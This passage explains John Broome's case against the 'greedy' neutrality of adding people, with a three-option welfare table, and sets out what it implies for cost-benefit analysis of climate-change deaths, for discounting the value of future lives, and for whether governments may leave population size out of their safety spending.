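| A | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 |

B adds a neutral life to A, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the woman gains more than the man loses and the two are more equal. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the man is worse off and a neutral life has been added, and something bad plus something neutral ought to be bad. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to the man.

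An economist can't ignore population under greedy neutrality, because a policy that saves many lives and also changes the number of future people may be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Broome applies this to global warming in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, where he cites an estimate of around 7 million deaths a year by 2100 if countries do little about it. Since warming will also change the size of the population, greedy neutrality could prevent anyone from concluding that it is bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition that adding a person is neutral. Adding a person is then generally either good or bad, and the value of the descendants may exceed the value of the lives saved. In *Cost‐benefit analysis and population* (2000), he allows that the single neutral level might be very vague, which would restore something like a neutral range, but he thinks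 this too has incredible implications for cost-benefit analysis.

Discounting would make the descendants matter less. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life two centuries from now counts about 1/370 as much as one today. Broome replies that the same rule would make the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the millions in the Second World War.

The intuition of neutrality about how many people there will be is still disputed. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that it can be defended if interpreted correctly. But many people who share the intuition also think that human extinction would be very bad, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality.

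Broome leaves governments one possible reason to ignore the size of the population when they decide how much to spend on safety. They might have no responsibility for it, just as a couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless even if having a child would make the world better. This could justify a health ministry in counting only the people its programme protects. An economist who wants to know how much better the world would be without the deaths would still have to count the extra people, because the goodness of the world depends partly on them.
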